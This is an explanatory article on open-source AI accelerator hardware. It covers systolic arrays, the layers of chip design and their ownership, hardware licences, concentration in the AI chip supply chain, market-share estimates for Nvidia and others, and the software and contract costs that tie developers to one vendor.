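# Open-source AI accelerator hardware and vendor lock-in

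## What is an open AI chip?

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to do the matrix arithmetic that neural networks need. Examples include Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (Tensor Processing Units). An accelerator is open if its designers have published its circuit design under a licence that lets other people modify it and have it made. Customers can buy or rent Nvidia's and Google's chips, but these are not open because the companies keep the design files private.

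How open an AI chip is depends on who may read, change and manufacture it. An accelerator has several layers, from the list of commands it executes to the software that sends it work. A chip can be open at one layer and closed at another because different companies hold the rights to different layers.

### The arithmetic an accelerator does

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function. Computing these sums for many inputs at once is a matrix multiplication. For example, matrix A might have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B rows (5, 6) and (7, 2). Each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top-left entry is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. The other three entries are 10, 43 and 26, and computing all four takes eight multiplications.

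A systolic array does these sums with few memory accesses. It is a grid of identical units, each connected only to its neighbours. In one tick of the chip's clock, a unit can multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. The rows of A enter from the left and the columns of B from the top. At every tick, A's numbers move one unit to the right and B's move one unit down. The second row of A and the second column of B start one tick late so the correct pairs meet.

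| Cycle | Top-left unit | Top-right unit | Bottom-left unit | Bottom-right unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | waiting | waiting | waiting |
| 2 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | 1×6 = 6 | 3×5 = 15 | waiting |
| 3 | done | 6 + 2×2 = **10** | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 3×6 = 18 |
| 4 | done | done | done | 18 + 4×2 = **26** |

An n×n array of this kind takes k + 2n − 2 cycles, where k is the number of products in each sum, according to *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015). The first pair of numbers takes 2n − 2 cycles to reach the unit in the bottom-right corner, which then takes k cycles to finish its sum. When k equals n, the total is 3n − 2, or 4 cycles for a 2×2 array. Tiny Tapeout's *2x2 Systolic Array Matrix Multiplier*, one of many small designs that share a single chip, is a real circuit of this size. It computes for two cycles and drains for two, with the same one-cycle delay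 on the second row and column.

Google's first TPU, in its data centres since 2015, has a grid of 256×256 units. Each unit does one multiply-add per cycle, so the full grid does 65,536 per cycle. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives a clock rate of 700 million cycles a second. At two operations per multiply-add, this gives the chip's stated peak of about 92 trillion operations a second. Two recent generations, v6e and TPU7x, still use grids of this size, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*.

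The TPU loads the weights into the grid and leaves them there, so only the inputs and running totals move. In the worked example, by contrast, the running totals stay in place while both matrices move, which *DiP* (2024) calls output-stationary. Moving both matrices at once would double the memory bandwidth the array needs.

The grid comes near its peak throughput only on long runs of data. *SystolicAttention* (2025) calculates that an N×N grid with fixed weights takes M + 3N − 1 cycles to process M input vectors, so it does useful work for M/(M + 3N − 1) of the time. With N = 256, the grid is busy 25% of the time on a run of 256 vectors and 84% on a run of 4,096. Google's chip hides part of the delay by loading the next block of weights while it works on the current one. Even so, Jouppi and colleagues found that memory bandwidth limited four of the six applications they measured.

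Designers accept these constraints because the grid saves energy. In an ordinary processor, control logic and memory access use far more energy than the arithmetic. A 256×256 array reuses each number it fetches more than 100 times. Jouppi (2025) estimates in *Architectures for the AI Era* that this reuse cuts energy overhead more than tenfold.

Systolic arrays are public knowledge. Researchers proposed them in the 1970s, and *SystolicAttention* notes that Gemmini, an open design, and Amazon's commercial NeuronCore accumulate results in the same way. Google owns a particular working version and everything around it. On the first TPU, the matrix unit took up only about a quarter of the silicon.

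### The layers of a chip, and who owns them

An **instruction set** is the list of commands a processor can execute. Compilers translate programs into these commands. Google's first TPU has about a dozen, including one that loads weights and one that multiplies matrices. An open instruction set, such as RISC-V, is a public specification that anyone may build to without a fee. Designers of AI chips typically write their own instruction sets, according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, while designers of general-purpose processors tend to license one from Intel or Arm.

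An instruction set doesn't specify a chip's circuits. Engineers describe those in register-transfer level (RTL) code, written in a language such as SystemVerilog, which defines the values the chip stores and the logic that acts on them at each clock tick. A design is open when its RTL is published under a licence that lets others modify it and manufacture chips from it. The rights to the RTL usually belong to the company that sells the chip, or to suppliers from which it buys ready-made blocks, known as cores.

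A design written in RTL can run on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure after manufacture, so no new silicon is needed. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab ran a port of OpenTPU, an academic re-creation of Google's first TPU, on a board costing about $300. AI coding agents wrote most of the code. The results matched a reference calculation. The board ran about twice as fast as the original Python simulation, but on small inputs it was slower than an ordinary processor with well-tuned software, largely because of the USB link to the host computer.

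FPGAs are also slower than custom chips. The FPGA array in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* had 28×28 units and an estimated throughput of 260 billion operations a second. The TPU that Google deployed in the same year has a peak throughput about 350 times higher, though on numbers with fewer bits.

**Layout.** To make new silicon, design software converts RTL into a layout, the exact geometry of every transistor and wire. A layout fits only one manufacturing process, so the designer needs a process design kit from the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip (TSMC is the best known). The kit contains pre-drawn logic cells, design rules and electrical parameters. Open Hardware Repository's *About PDK*, an engineer's notes from a 2019 conference, explains that the kit's terms usually forbid publishing anything derived from it, including a layout, which refers to the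 kit's cells. Drawing every transistor by hand doesn't avoid the restriction, because the engineer still uses the foundry's rules.

An open layout would thus need an open kit. Even CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory and an active promoter of open hardware, uses a 28-nanometre kit that comes with non-disclosure agreements and a commercial contract, according to its slides (2021). In *FOSS, FSI and licenses*, Louërat, Chaput and Chotin (2021) complain that such agreements prevent engineers from sharing designs and that small firms and universities cannot afford design-software licences. The software is the easier obstacle to remove. In *Accelerating AI with open source hardware and software*, Jones and Bennett describe open tools for FPGA designs and say that open technology can also turn such designs into manufactured chips.

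**Manufacture.** The designer sends the finished layout to a foundry, a step called tape-out. Openness at this layer would mean publishing the manufacturing process, but anyone who wanted to use it would still have to build a plant. The foundry owns the process and chooses its customers. Some contracts also tie a designer to a single foundry, according to *open cores, ISAs, etc* (2021), a post on the personal blog ariadne.space.

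**Packaging.** A large accelerator now consists of several pieces of silicon in one package. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, Google's TPU7x combines two compute chiplets with 192 GiB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor. StorageReview reports that Meta's in-house accelerator, the MTIA 300, joins one compute chiplet, two network chiplets and several HBM stacks. With open packaging, the specifications for the connections would be public, so a designer could combine pieces from different suppliers. Publishing the compute chiplet's RTL does not open the HBM designs, which memory makers own, or the assembly methods, which packaging firms own.

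**Firmware** is the software that runs on small controllers inside the chip, and it normally comes from the chip's vendor. On Nvidia's GPUs, a controller called the GSP turns high-level commands from the host computer into settings for the chip's internal registers, and it can access everything in the GPU, including memory. Firmware would be open if its source code were published and the chip accepted the owner's modified version. An open hardware licence does not guarantee this, because CERN treats firmware as separate software and allows closed firmware on openly licensed hardware.

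The **compiler and drivers** translate a model written in a framework such as PyTorch into the chip's instructions. The vendor usually writes them, sometimes as open source. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is proprietary. Developers can use open-source software with TPU7x, such as MaxText to train models and vLLM to run them.

### Standard, design and software

People use "open" to describe a standard, a design or a software stack, and each gives an outsider something different. The design in the table comes from Sharma's *2x2 MAC Systolic array with DFT*. Sharma forked another designer's published array and submitted it for manufacture on a shared chip.

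| What is open | Example | What an outsider gets | What stays with the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | RISC-V controllers in Nvidia's GPUs | A free specification to build to | The controllers' RTL and the rest of the GPU |
| Design | Sharma's 2×2 systolic array | RTL to study, change and have made | The foundry's manufacturing process |
| Software stack | Google's TPU7x with MaxText and vLLM | Code to run and modify | The chip's design and control over access to it |

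A chip based on RISC-V is not necessarily open, as Nvidia's chips show. RISC-V is a specification, and a company that builds a processor to it may keep the source code completely closed, according to guidance from RISC-V International, the Swiss non-profit that maintains the specification. In 2016, Nvidia began moving its internal controllers to RISC-V, using cores it develops in-house. Its chips typically contain between 10 and 40 of these cores, and it shipped more than a billion cores in 2024, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). The GPU's compute cores use Nvidia's own instruction set, according to RISC-V International's *Nvidia to ship a billion of RISC-V cores in 2024* (2024), and RISC-V is used only in the circuits that control them.

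Meta puts RISC-V closer to the arithmetic, with two RISC-V vector cores beside the matrix engine in each processing element of the MTIA 300. But SemiAnalysis reported that the RISC-V cores in an earlier MTIA chip were licensed from a supplier called Andes. A good implementation of RISC-V may well cost money, even though the instruction set is free.

RISC-V's supporters sometimes blur the distinction between the specification and the chips built on it. Keshri, Singh and colleagues write in *RISC-V and Machine Learning* (2026) that RISC-V allows customisation without vendor lock-in. This is a fair description of the specification, which no single company can withdraw or start charging for, but it is less reliable for the chips. Designers may add their own instructions, and software that depends on one vendor's additions will not run on another vendor's processor. Nvidia submitted its pointer-masking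 extension to the common standard, but its extension for 2-kilobyte memory pages remains unique to Nvidia. Keshri and colleagues also list fragmentation among the field's problems.

### What a hardware licence permits

RTL published on a website needs a licence to be an open design, because copyright by default bars anyone else from copying the files, modifying them or making hardware from them. *The CERN Open Hardware Licence for FPGA Designs* (Serrano, 2026) compares the main options. Permissive licences, such as Solderpad and Apache 2 (common in RISC-V projects), let a company take a design, improve it and sell the chip without publishing anything, while reciprocal licences require sharing.

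Suppose a company builds an openly licensed systolic array into a larger accelerator. If the array is under CERN's weakly reciprocal licence, the company must share its changes to the array but may keep the rest of the chip closed. If the array is under the strongly reciprocal version, the company must give everyone who receives the chip access to the source of the complete design.

The strong version of the CERN licence can rarely be used for manufactured chips, because the finished design includes cells from the foundry's process design kit. The licence does not exempt these cells, and the foundry forbids their publication. CERN accepts that this restricts the strong version to the very few cases where the kit is itself open, and it directs designers with proprietary kits to the weak version. The 2019 conference notes include a more pessimistic prediction, that only a permissive licence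 would work, but they predate the final text of 2020. The designer of an accelerator for a proprietary process therefore cannot use the strongest legal guarantee that later versions stay open. A competitor can add closed circuits around the open part and be required to publish little or nothing.

The strongly reciprocal CERN licence (CERN, 2020) covers any of the licensor's own patents that the design needs, and it ends the rights of a user who brings a patent suit over the design. It gives no assurance about patents that other companies hold, so whoever manufactures an open accelerator bears the risk of infringing them.

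An open licence gives permission to make the chip or have it made, but it doesn't bind the foundry, which never agreed to it. Getting a foundry to sign a contract, share its design kit and reserve production capacity takes a separate negotiation. Someone who downloads a complete accelerator design may therefore have the right to manufacture it but no means of doing so.

### Lock-in and the case for openness

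Vendor lock-in occurs when a customer stays with a supplier, even though a rival offers a better product or price, because switching would cost more than the customer would gain. For example, a laboratory would stay with its current supplier if a rival's chips would save it $2 million but rewriting and retesting its software would cost $3 million.

Any layer can add to the switching cost S. Code tuned for one vendor's chip needs rework for another's, and a chip designer who changes foundry must redo the layout. Opening a layer therefore weakens lock-in only if the switching cost arises there. Converge Digest, citing Meta's own account, reports that Meta's software stack, built around PyTorch and other open-source components, lets developers move models between GPUs and MTIA chips without rewriting them. This eases lock-in even though both kinds of chip are closed. An open accelerator with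 poor software would ease it less for the same developers.

Advocates of open designs make three broad claims. The first is that open designs help competition, because a new company that starts from published RTL need not pay for the basic circuits or reinvent them. The company saves money on those circuits but still pays the same for layout, manufacture and packaging. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab, which favours open hardware, concedes that open hardware does not make chips any cheaper.

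Supporters also claim that open chips are more secure. Outsiders can search the published RTL for mistakes and hidden functions, which they cannot do with a closed design. They still need a way to verify that a physical chip matches that RTL.

The remaining claim is independence, meaning that no supplier or government can take back a design that everyone already holds. RISC-V is an early test. The organisation behind it, RISC-V International, moved from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020. CSET interprets the move as partly an effort to insulate the organisation from geopolitics, but RISC-V International denies that any one country or event prompted it. Members of the US Congress have since objected to China's role in RISC-V, and CSET concluded that the US government could do little to restrict a standard published abroad. RTL can cross borders in the same way, but few companies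 have factories that can make advanced chips.

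## How concentrated is the supply of AI chips?

By the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips made up about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022. One foundry, TSMC, had manufactured nearly all the chips that Nvidia and its main rivals designed. Several other steps in the supply chain each depend on one to three companies. Publishing a chip's RTL opens only the design step, so its effect on competition depends partly on which steps are concentrated.

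### From design to packaging

*Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025) collected these market shares for the competition committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries. Most come from earlier studies and press reports. The 99% figure is TSMC's own, from 2024.

| Step | Largest suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Over 80% of GPUs for AI |
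| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens | Over 60% together |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Over 80% of advanced tools |
| Manufacture | TSMC | 90% of the most advanced chips, 99% of AI accelerators |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Over 60% together, SK Hynix alone over 50% |
| Packaging | TSMC, Samsung and Intel | No figure |

Some of these figures are minimums, so a share given as "over 60%" can be much higher. For example, the three HBM makers supply nearly all the world's HBM.

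Design software lays out, simulates and checks a circuit. Vendors develop it alongside the foundries' process design kits so that a foundry can manufacture the finished layout. Jackson and Hogg name Siemens as the third large supplier in their table, but Arm in their text. The text gives Cadence, Synopsys and Arm more than 60% of design software and 70% of cores. It probably combines two markets, because Arm mainly licenses ready-made cores. An open accelerator could replace some of these cores, but not the software that works with a foundry's kit.

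A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The latest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print features smaller than a virus. ASML was still the only supplier of EUV machines in November 2026, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines, but neither has brought an EUV machine to market. ASML has bought some of its own key suppliers, including a maker of light sources, and owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. It also sells EUV machines to Intel, so access to the machines cannot by itself explain TSMC's lead over other foundries.

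TSMC had just over 60% of all contract chip manufacturing in 2024, but 90% for the most advanced chips. The 90% figure still seems about right. Epoch AI uses it for processes of 5 nanometres and below, with a range of 85% to 95%. The 99% figure for TSMC's share of AI accelerators looks slightly high for 2025. Huawei, which lost access to TSMC because of US export controls, accounted for roughly 6% of that year's AI chips and used a separate supply chain to make them. This suggests TSMC's share was nearer 94% by number of chips. It would be higher by computing capacity, because Huawei's chips are less powerful.

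Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes TSMC as the manufacturer for all the large cloud companies that design their own accelerators. TSMC's potential competitors include Intel, which has started large-scale production of advanced chips in the United States, and Samsung, which has a $16.5 billion contract to make a future Tesla AI chip.

HBM has become the most expensive part of an accelerator. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Somala, 2026) estimates that its share of component costs grew from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. One reason is that each chip carries more of it. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB, while its B300 has 288 GB. Nvidia's share of all HBM consumption rose from roughly 45% to over 75% over the same period. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and Somala expects the shortage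 to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines to equip them.

Advanced packaging is also concentrated at TSMC. Its CoWoS process (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which gives the short, dense connections an accelerator needs. Nearly all high-end accelerators use it. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. Forecasts for the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 130,000. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has secured about 60% of the 2026 allocation, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%, which leaves roughly 14% for everyone else.

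Some of these bottlenecks would be easier for a newcomer to get past than others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, the silicon that foundries make into processors. Makers of phones, PCs and networking chips bought most of the rest. An AI company that needed more wafers could outbid those buyers, but one that needed more HBM or packaging usually had to wait for new production lines. So in 2025, a company with a finished open design and enough money would probably have found it easier to get its processors made than to get them packaged with memory. Wafers may also become scarcer as Nvidia's next generation of chips moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

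### Estimating each designer's sales

Chip designers seldom say how many accelerators they sell, and Google does not disclose its TPU volumes at all. The most detailed public estimates are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database covering Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPU7x, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

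To estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported revenue from AI computing products, which came to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. It splits this revenue among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, then divides each model's share by its estimated average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% above Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% below his figure.

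The estimates for other designers rest on weaker evidence. Broadcom, a chip company that supplies Google with TPUs, reports its revenue from AI chips. Epoch AI estimates how much of this revenue comes from Google and divides that amount by the likely price of a TPU, which it calculates from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on one company disclosure for Amazon and on outside analysts' work for Huawei.

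The upper end of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals is typically about twice the lower end. Epoch AI has also revised its estimates substantially. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36%, mainly because it concluded that Google had moved to newer chips sooner than it had assumed. In March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

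Epoch AI's figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 give Nvidia 65% of cumulative capacity and Google 18%, with Amazon, AMD and Huawei sharing the other 17%. Its November 2026 overview puts Nvidia's share for the same quarter slightly higher, at over 66%. Errors of the size seen so far would still leave Nvidia with a majority. If Google's true total were double the estimate, Nvidia would have 55%. The database leaves out the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch AI says these are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

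### Why published shares for Nvidia differ

Published figures for Nvidia's share range from about 60% to over 90%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates for the third quarter of 2025 alone yield four very different shares.

| What one counts | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Number of chips, all five designers | 38% |
| Computing capacity, all five designers | 61% |
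| Spending, all five designers | 77% |
| Spending, Nvidia and AMD only | 95% |

Nvidia accounted for 38% of the chips but 61% of the computing capacity in that quarter because its chips were more powerful. They averaged 2.3 H100-equivalents each, compared with 0.9 for the other four designers' chips.

Nvidia's share is 61% by computing power but 77% by spending because its chips cost more per unit of computing power. Epoch AI assumes a customer pays about $43,000 for Nvidia's B300, or $17,000 per H100-equivalent. Google pays Broadcom an estimated $11,700 for a TPU7x, or $5,000 per H100-equivalent. Part of the difference is Nvidia's profit, since its gross margin is over 70%. Google's price also leaves out the salaries of its own TPU designers. The spending figure therefore overstates Nvidia's share of the world's computing power, but it is a good guide to how much of the industry's money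 Nvidia receives.

The 95% figure leaves out Huawei's chips and those that Google and Amazon order for their own data centres. Nvidia and AMD are the two large designers that sell accelerators to customers around the world. A university or start-up that wants to own its hardware has mostly had to choose between them, so the 95% figure comes closest to describing its options. Jackson and Hogg's figure of over 80% also covers only GPUs, so it excludes TPUs and Amazon's chips.

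Nvidia had 61% of the capacity sold in that quarter but 64% of all capacity sold up to then, because the total includes years in which it faced less competition. The difference is larger for the number of chips, of which Nvidia had about half of the cumulative total at the end of 2025. All these figures predate the cut to Amazon's numbers. If Amazon's figure for that quarter was too high by the same proportion, Nvidia's share of capacity would be about 64%.

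Newspapers and market analysts often quote market shares without saying what they measure. Tom's Hardware, for instance, gave Nvidia about 70% of the AI chip market in May 2026. That figure could fit either Epoch AI's capacity figures or its spending figures, so it is not evidence that Nvidia's position has changed.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

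On Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Nvidia contributes 65² = 4,225 and Google 18² = 324, or 4,549 together. The remaining 17% adds little, however the other designers divide it:

- If Amazon, AMD and Huawei have equal shares, they add about 96 points, for a total of about 4,650.
- If one of them has nearly all of it, it adds up to 17² = 289 points, for a total of about 4,840.

The result is about two and a half times the threshold. Using Nvidia's slightly higher share from the November 2026 overview would raise the result by roughly 100 points.

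This calculation counts a TPU in Google's own data centre as competing with a GPU that anyone can buy. The index is much higher when only the designers that sell on the open market are included. Up to the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia had 87% of the capacity these firms sold, AMD 8% and Huawei 5%, which gives an index of about 7,660. Huawei's customers are mostly in China, and excluding it raises the index to about 8,400.

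The two versions are becoming harder to separate because Google has begun to sell TPUs outright. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed to buying around 400,000 of them and renting another 600,000. Adding 400,000 TPU7x chips to the open-market total would lower the index from 7,660 to about 6,700, which is still far above the threshold.

A high index does not show that a company has done anything wrong. Jackson and Hogg point out that high market shares and profits can be a reward for heavy spending on research, and that the prospect of dominating a market encourages firms to innovate. But they warn that a firm may later protect its position by other means, such as buying small rivals. The index's reliability also depends on how the market is defined, and the OECD has not formally defined any of these markets.

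By the same measure, manufacturing is more concentrated than design. TSMC has 90% of advanced capacity, which alone adds 8,100 to the score, and nearly every accelerator designer is a TSMC customer.

### Large buyers are designing their own chips

Nvidia's main competition now comes from its own customers. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft design accelerators for their data centres but still buy Nvidia's. According to a forecast reported by Tom's Hardware, servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. In the same forecast, shipments of custom chips grow by 44.6% that year, compared with 16.1% for GPUs sold on the open market.

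These companies can afford a chip programme because they use so much computing power. The five largest US cloud and data-centre operators (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. The other four companies got most of their capacity from Nvidia.

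Google's programme is the largest of its kind and is growing fast. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, Epoch AI, 2026). Their computing capacity grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful.

A doubling in one quarter is weak evidence that Google is gaining on Nvidia. Epoch AI's January estimates put TPU shipments at about 800,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, so the capacity shipped grew about 2.5-fold over the following year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that sales by the whole industry have grown at the same annual rate since 2024. If the industry kept to that rate, Google's share of new capacity stayed at about a fifth. The comparison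 is rough, partly because the 2026 figure covers only TPUs shipped by Broadcom, and Google also works with MediaTek.

Outside demand could raise Google's share. Customers could once only rent TPUs from Google, but they now have more than one way to get them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in one week of October 2026 OpenAI announced plans to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first large cloud company other than Google to offer them. Anthropic disclosed about $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs in the filing for its stock-market listing.

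A company that designs its own chips still depends on suppliers. Google decides the TPU's architecture, but Broadcom turns it into a physical layout and orders the chips from TSMC. Google buys the finished TPUs from Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on them at 50% to 65%. The two companies have worked together since 2014, and in April 2026 they signed a long-term agreement covering future generations, as City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reported.

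Meta and OpenAI are also Broadcom customers, and Broadcom had begun shipping OpenAI's first chip by September 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $8.4 billion in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year. It forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

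Design services are also concentrated, though analysts disagree about how long that will last. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom and Marvell together hold about 95% of the market for co-designing custom accelerators. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) projects that Broadcom will have only 60% and Marvell 8% in 2027, partly because of competition from MediaTek. If so, cloud companies will have more design partners to choose from.

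The large cloud companies' accelerators are all closed designs. They give their owners an alternative to Nvidia and some outside customers another chip to rent or buy. Competition in design has so far come from companies rich enough to start their own closed programmes.

Manufacturing has not diversified in the same way. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reports an analyst's claim that Google could overtake Nvidia in volume within two years, and that this growth could push it to use Intel's foundry. For now, most companies trying to reduce their dependence on Nvidia are competing with it for TSMC's packaging capacity.

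## What ties AI developers to one chip vendor?

AI developers can buy or rent accelerators from several companies, yet most still use Nvidia's. Its chips are fast, and it has reserved much of the capacity for making them. Customers who want to leave also face switching costs from software written for CUDA, equipment that works only with Nvidia's chips, long contracts and the fear of losing their place in the queue for chips. Publishing the design of a rival chip would leave most of these costs in place. The main benefit would come after a customer had moved to the open chip. If several companies made it, the customer could then change supplier without porting its software again.

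### Code written for CUDA

Most AI developers write a model in a framework such as PyTorch instead of programming the chip directly. The model is a series of operations, such as matrix multiplication, and for each one PyTorch runs a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. Nvidia's CUDA gives developers a language for writing kernels, a compiler and libraries of finished kernels. One of these libraries, cuBLAS, handles matrix multiplication, and Nvidia keeps its source code closed.

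A kernel has to be tuned to a particular chip to run fast. It splits a matrix into blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory and divides the work among thousands of threads so that few of them are idle. Another vendor's chip has different amounts of memory and groups its threads differently, so an engineer has to retune or rewrite the kernel. Liang (2026) argues in *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory* that Nvidia's power in AI has depended on CUDA as well as on the performance of its GPUs.

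A language model uses only a few kernels heavily. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) measured where two language models spent their time on Nvidia's A100 GPU. Between 80% and 86% of it went to kernels that engineers had already optimised, mainly those in cuBLAS and the attention kernel FlashAttention. In the larger model, four cuBLAS kernels took 83% of the time. A rival chip vendor therefore needs to match only a handful of kernels to run a standard language model well, although these are the ones engineers have optimised most.

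Developers with unusual models or their own serving software have more code to port. For example, the serving program vLLM has its own CUDA kernels for attention and memory management, which someone has to rewrite for another vendor's chip.

CUDA also has a network effect, because each new user may publish a library or fix a bug that makes it more useful to others. Rival platforms have trouble starting this process because the benefits of porting software to them are spread across many companies. Suppose porting a popular library to a rival chip would cost $2 million and save each of 50 companies $100,000. Together they would save $5 million, but no single company would pay for the work. Jackson and Hogg note that this is why challengers often lead open-source projects, which let them pool their resources.

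Even PyTorch, which anyone may use and modify, was built around Nvidia's chips. According to *谷歌开源 TorchTPU，挑战英伟达 AI 生态主导地位* (杨, 2026), these chips were already the standard for AI research when Meta developed PyTorch in 2016, so Meta designed many of its functions to suit them. Amazon is now contributing code to PyTorch that separates these functions from Nvidia's hardware.

### Links, racks, contracts and queues

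The largest models don't fit on one accelerator, so developers split them across many. The chips exchange partial results at almost every layer of the model, and they sit idle if the connection between them is slow. Nvidia's proprietary connection, NVLink, gives each Blackwell GPU 1.8 terabytes a second, about 14 times the rate of a standard PCIe 5.0 slot, and can join 72 GPUs in a rack. AMD's GPUs don't support NVLink, so a customer who wants to switch to them has to replace the whole rack rather than a few GPUs at a time. Nvidia began offering NVLink to other chip designers in 2025, but it still controls the technology.

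UALink is an open standard for the same purpose. A group that includes AMD, Intel, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published the first version in April 2025, which allows up to 1,024 accelerators to be linked. With a common standard, a customer could buy switches from one company and accelerators from another. Mixing two vendors' accelerators in one job would still rarely make sense, because they would need different kernels and the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones.

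The data centre can also tie a customer to a vendor. Jackson and Hogg explain that changing suppliers can mean reconfiguring the data centre, updating firmware and modifying the power and cooling systems. Google, Meta and Microsoft support an effort by the Open Compute Project, an industry group, to make such equipment interchangeable. Customers who rent computing power avoid these costs, but their cloud provider may charge them to move data out.

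Large customers often sign multi-year contracts with volume commitments, favoured prices or exclusivity clauses. A company that has committed to buy a certain number of GPUs saves little by switching to a cheaper rival until the contract ends. Many customers accept these terms because they fear a shortage. Jackson and Hogg warn that a supplier can serve its preferred partners first when chips are scarce, but they do not accuse Nvidia of doing so.

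A close relationship with Nvidia can bring financial benefits. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, and has agreed to buy, through 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. Scarcity also limits the alternatives to Nvidia. An analyst quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* says that Nvidia's supply commitments of more than $100 billion make it harder for smaller rivals to secure enough capacity.

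But long queues can also drive customers away. *AI Hardware Survey* (Blake, 2026) reports that companies ordering Nvidia's B200 GPUs in May 2026 faced waits of 12 to 18 months, which pushed buyers towards AMD, custom chips and smaller cloud providers. Scarcity therefore ties customers at the front of the queue to Nvidia much more strongly than those at the back.

### When does switching pay?

A customer gains from switching if the total saving exceeds the cost of porting and delay. Suppose it spends A dollars a year on chips, a rival is cheaper by a fraction s, and it will use the rival's chips for T years. It should switch if

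s × A × T > P + D

where P is the cost of porting its software and D is the cost of any delay.

Suppose that porting costs $20 million, a rival's chips are 30% cheaper and there is no delay. A buyer spending $100 million a year saves $30 million annually and recovers the porting cost in eight months. A buyer spending $10 million a year saves $3 million annually and needs almost seven years. By then its chips would be badly out of date, since Nvidia now overhauls its designs every year. The table shows how long each buyer takes to recover the porting cost if one assumption changes. All the figures are illustrative.

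| Change to the example | Spends $100 million a year | Spends $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| Ported software reaches 80% of full speed | 19 months | 16 years |
| Nvidia raises its prices by 15% | 5 months | 4.4 years |
| New chips sit idle for six months | 22 months | 7.8 years |
| AI tools cut the cost of porting to $5 million | 2 months | 20 months |

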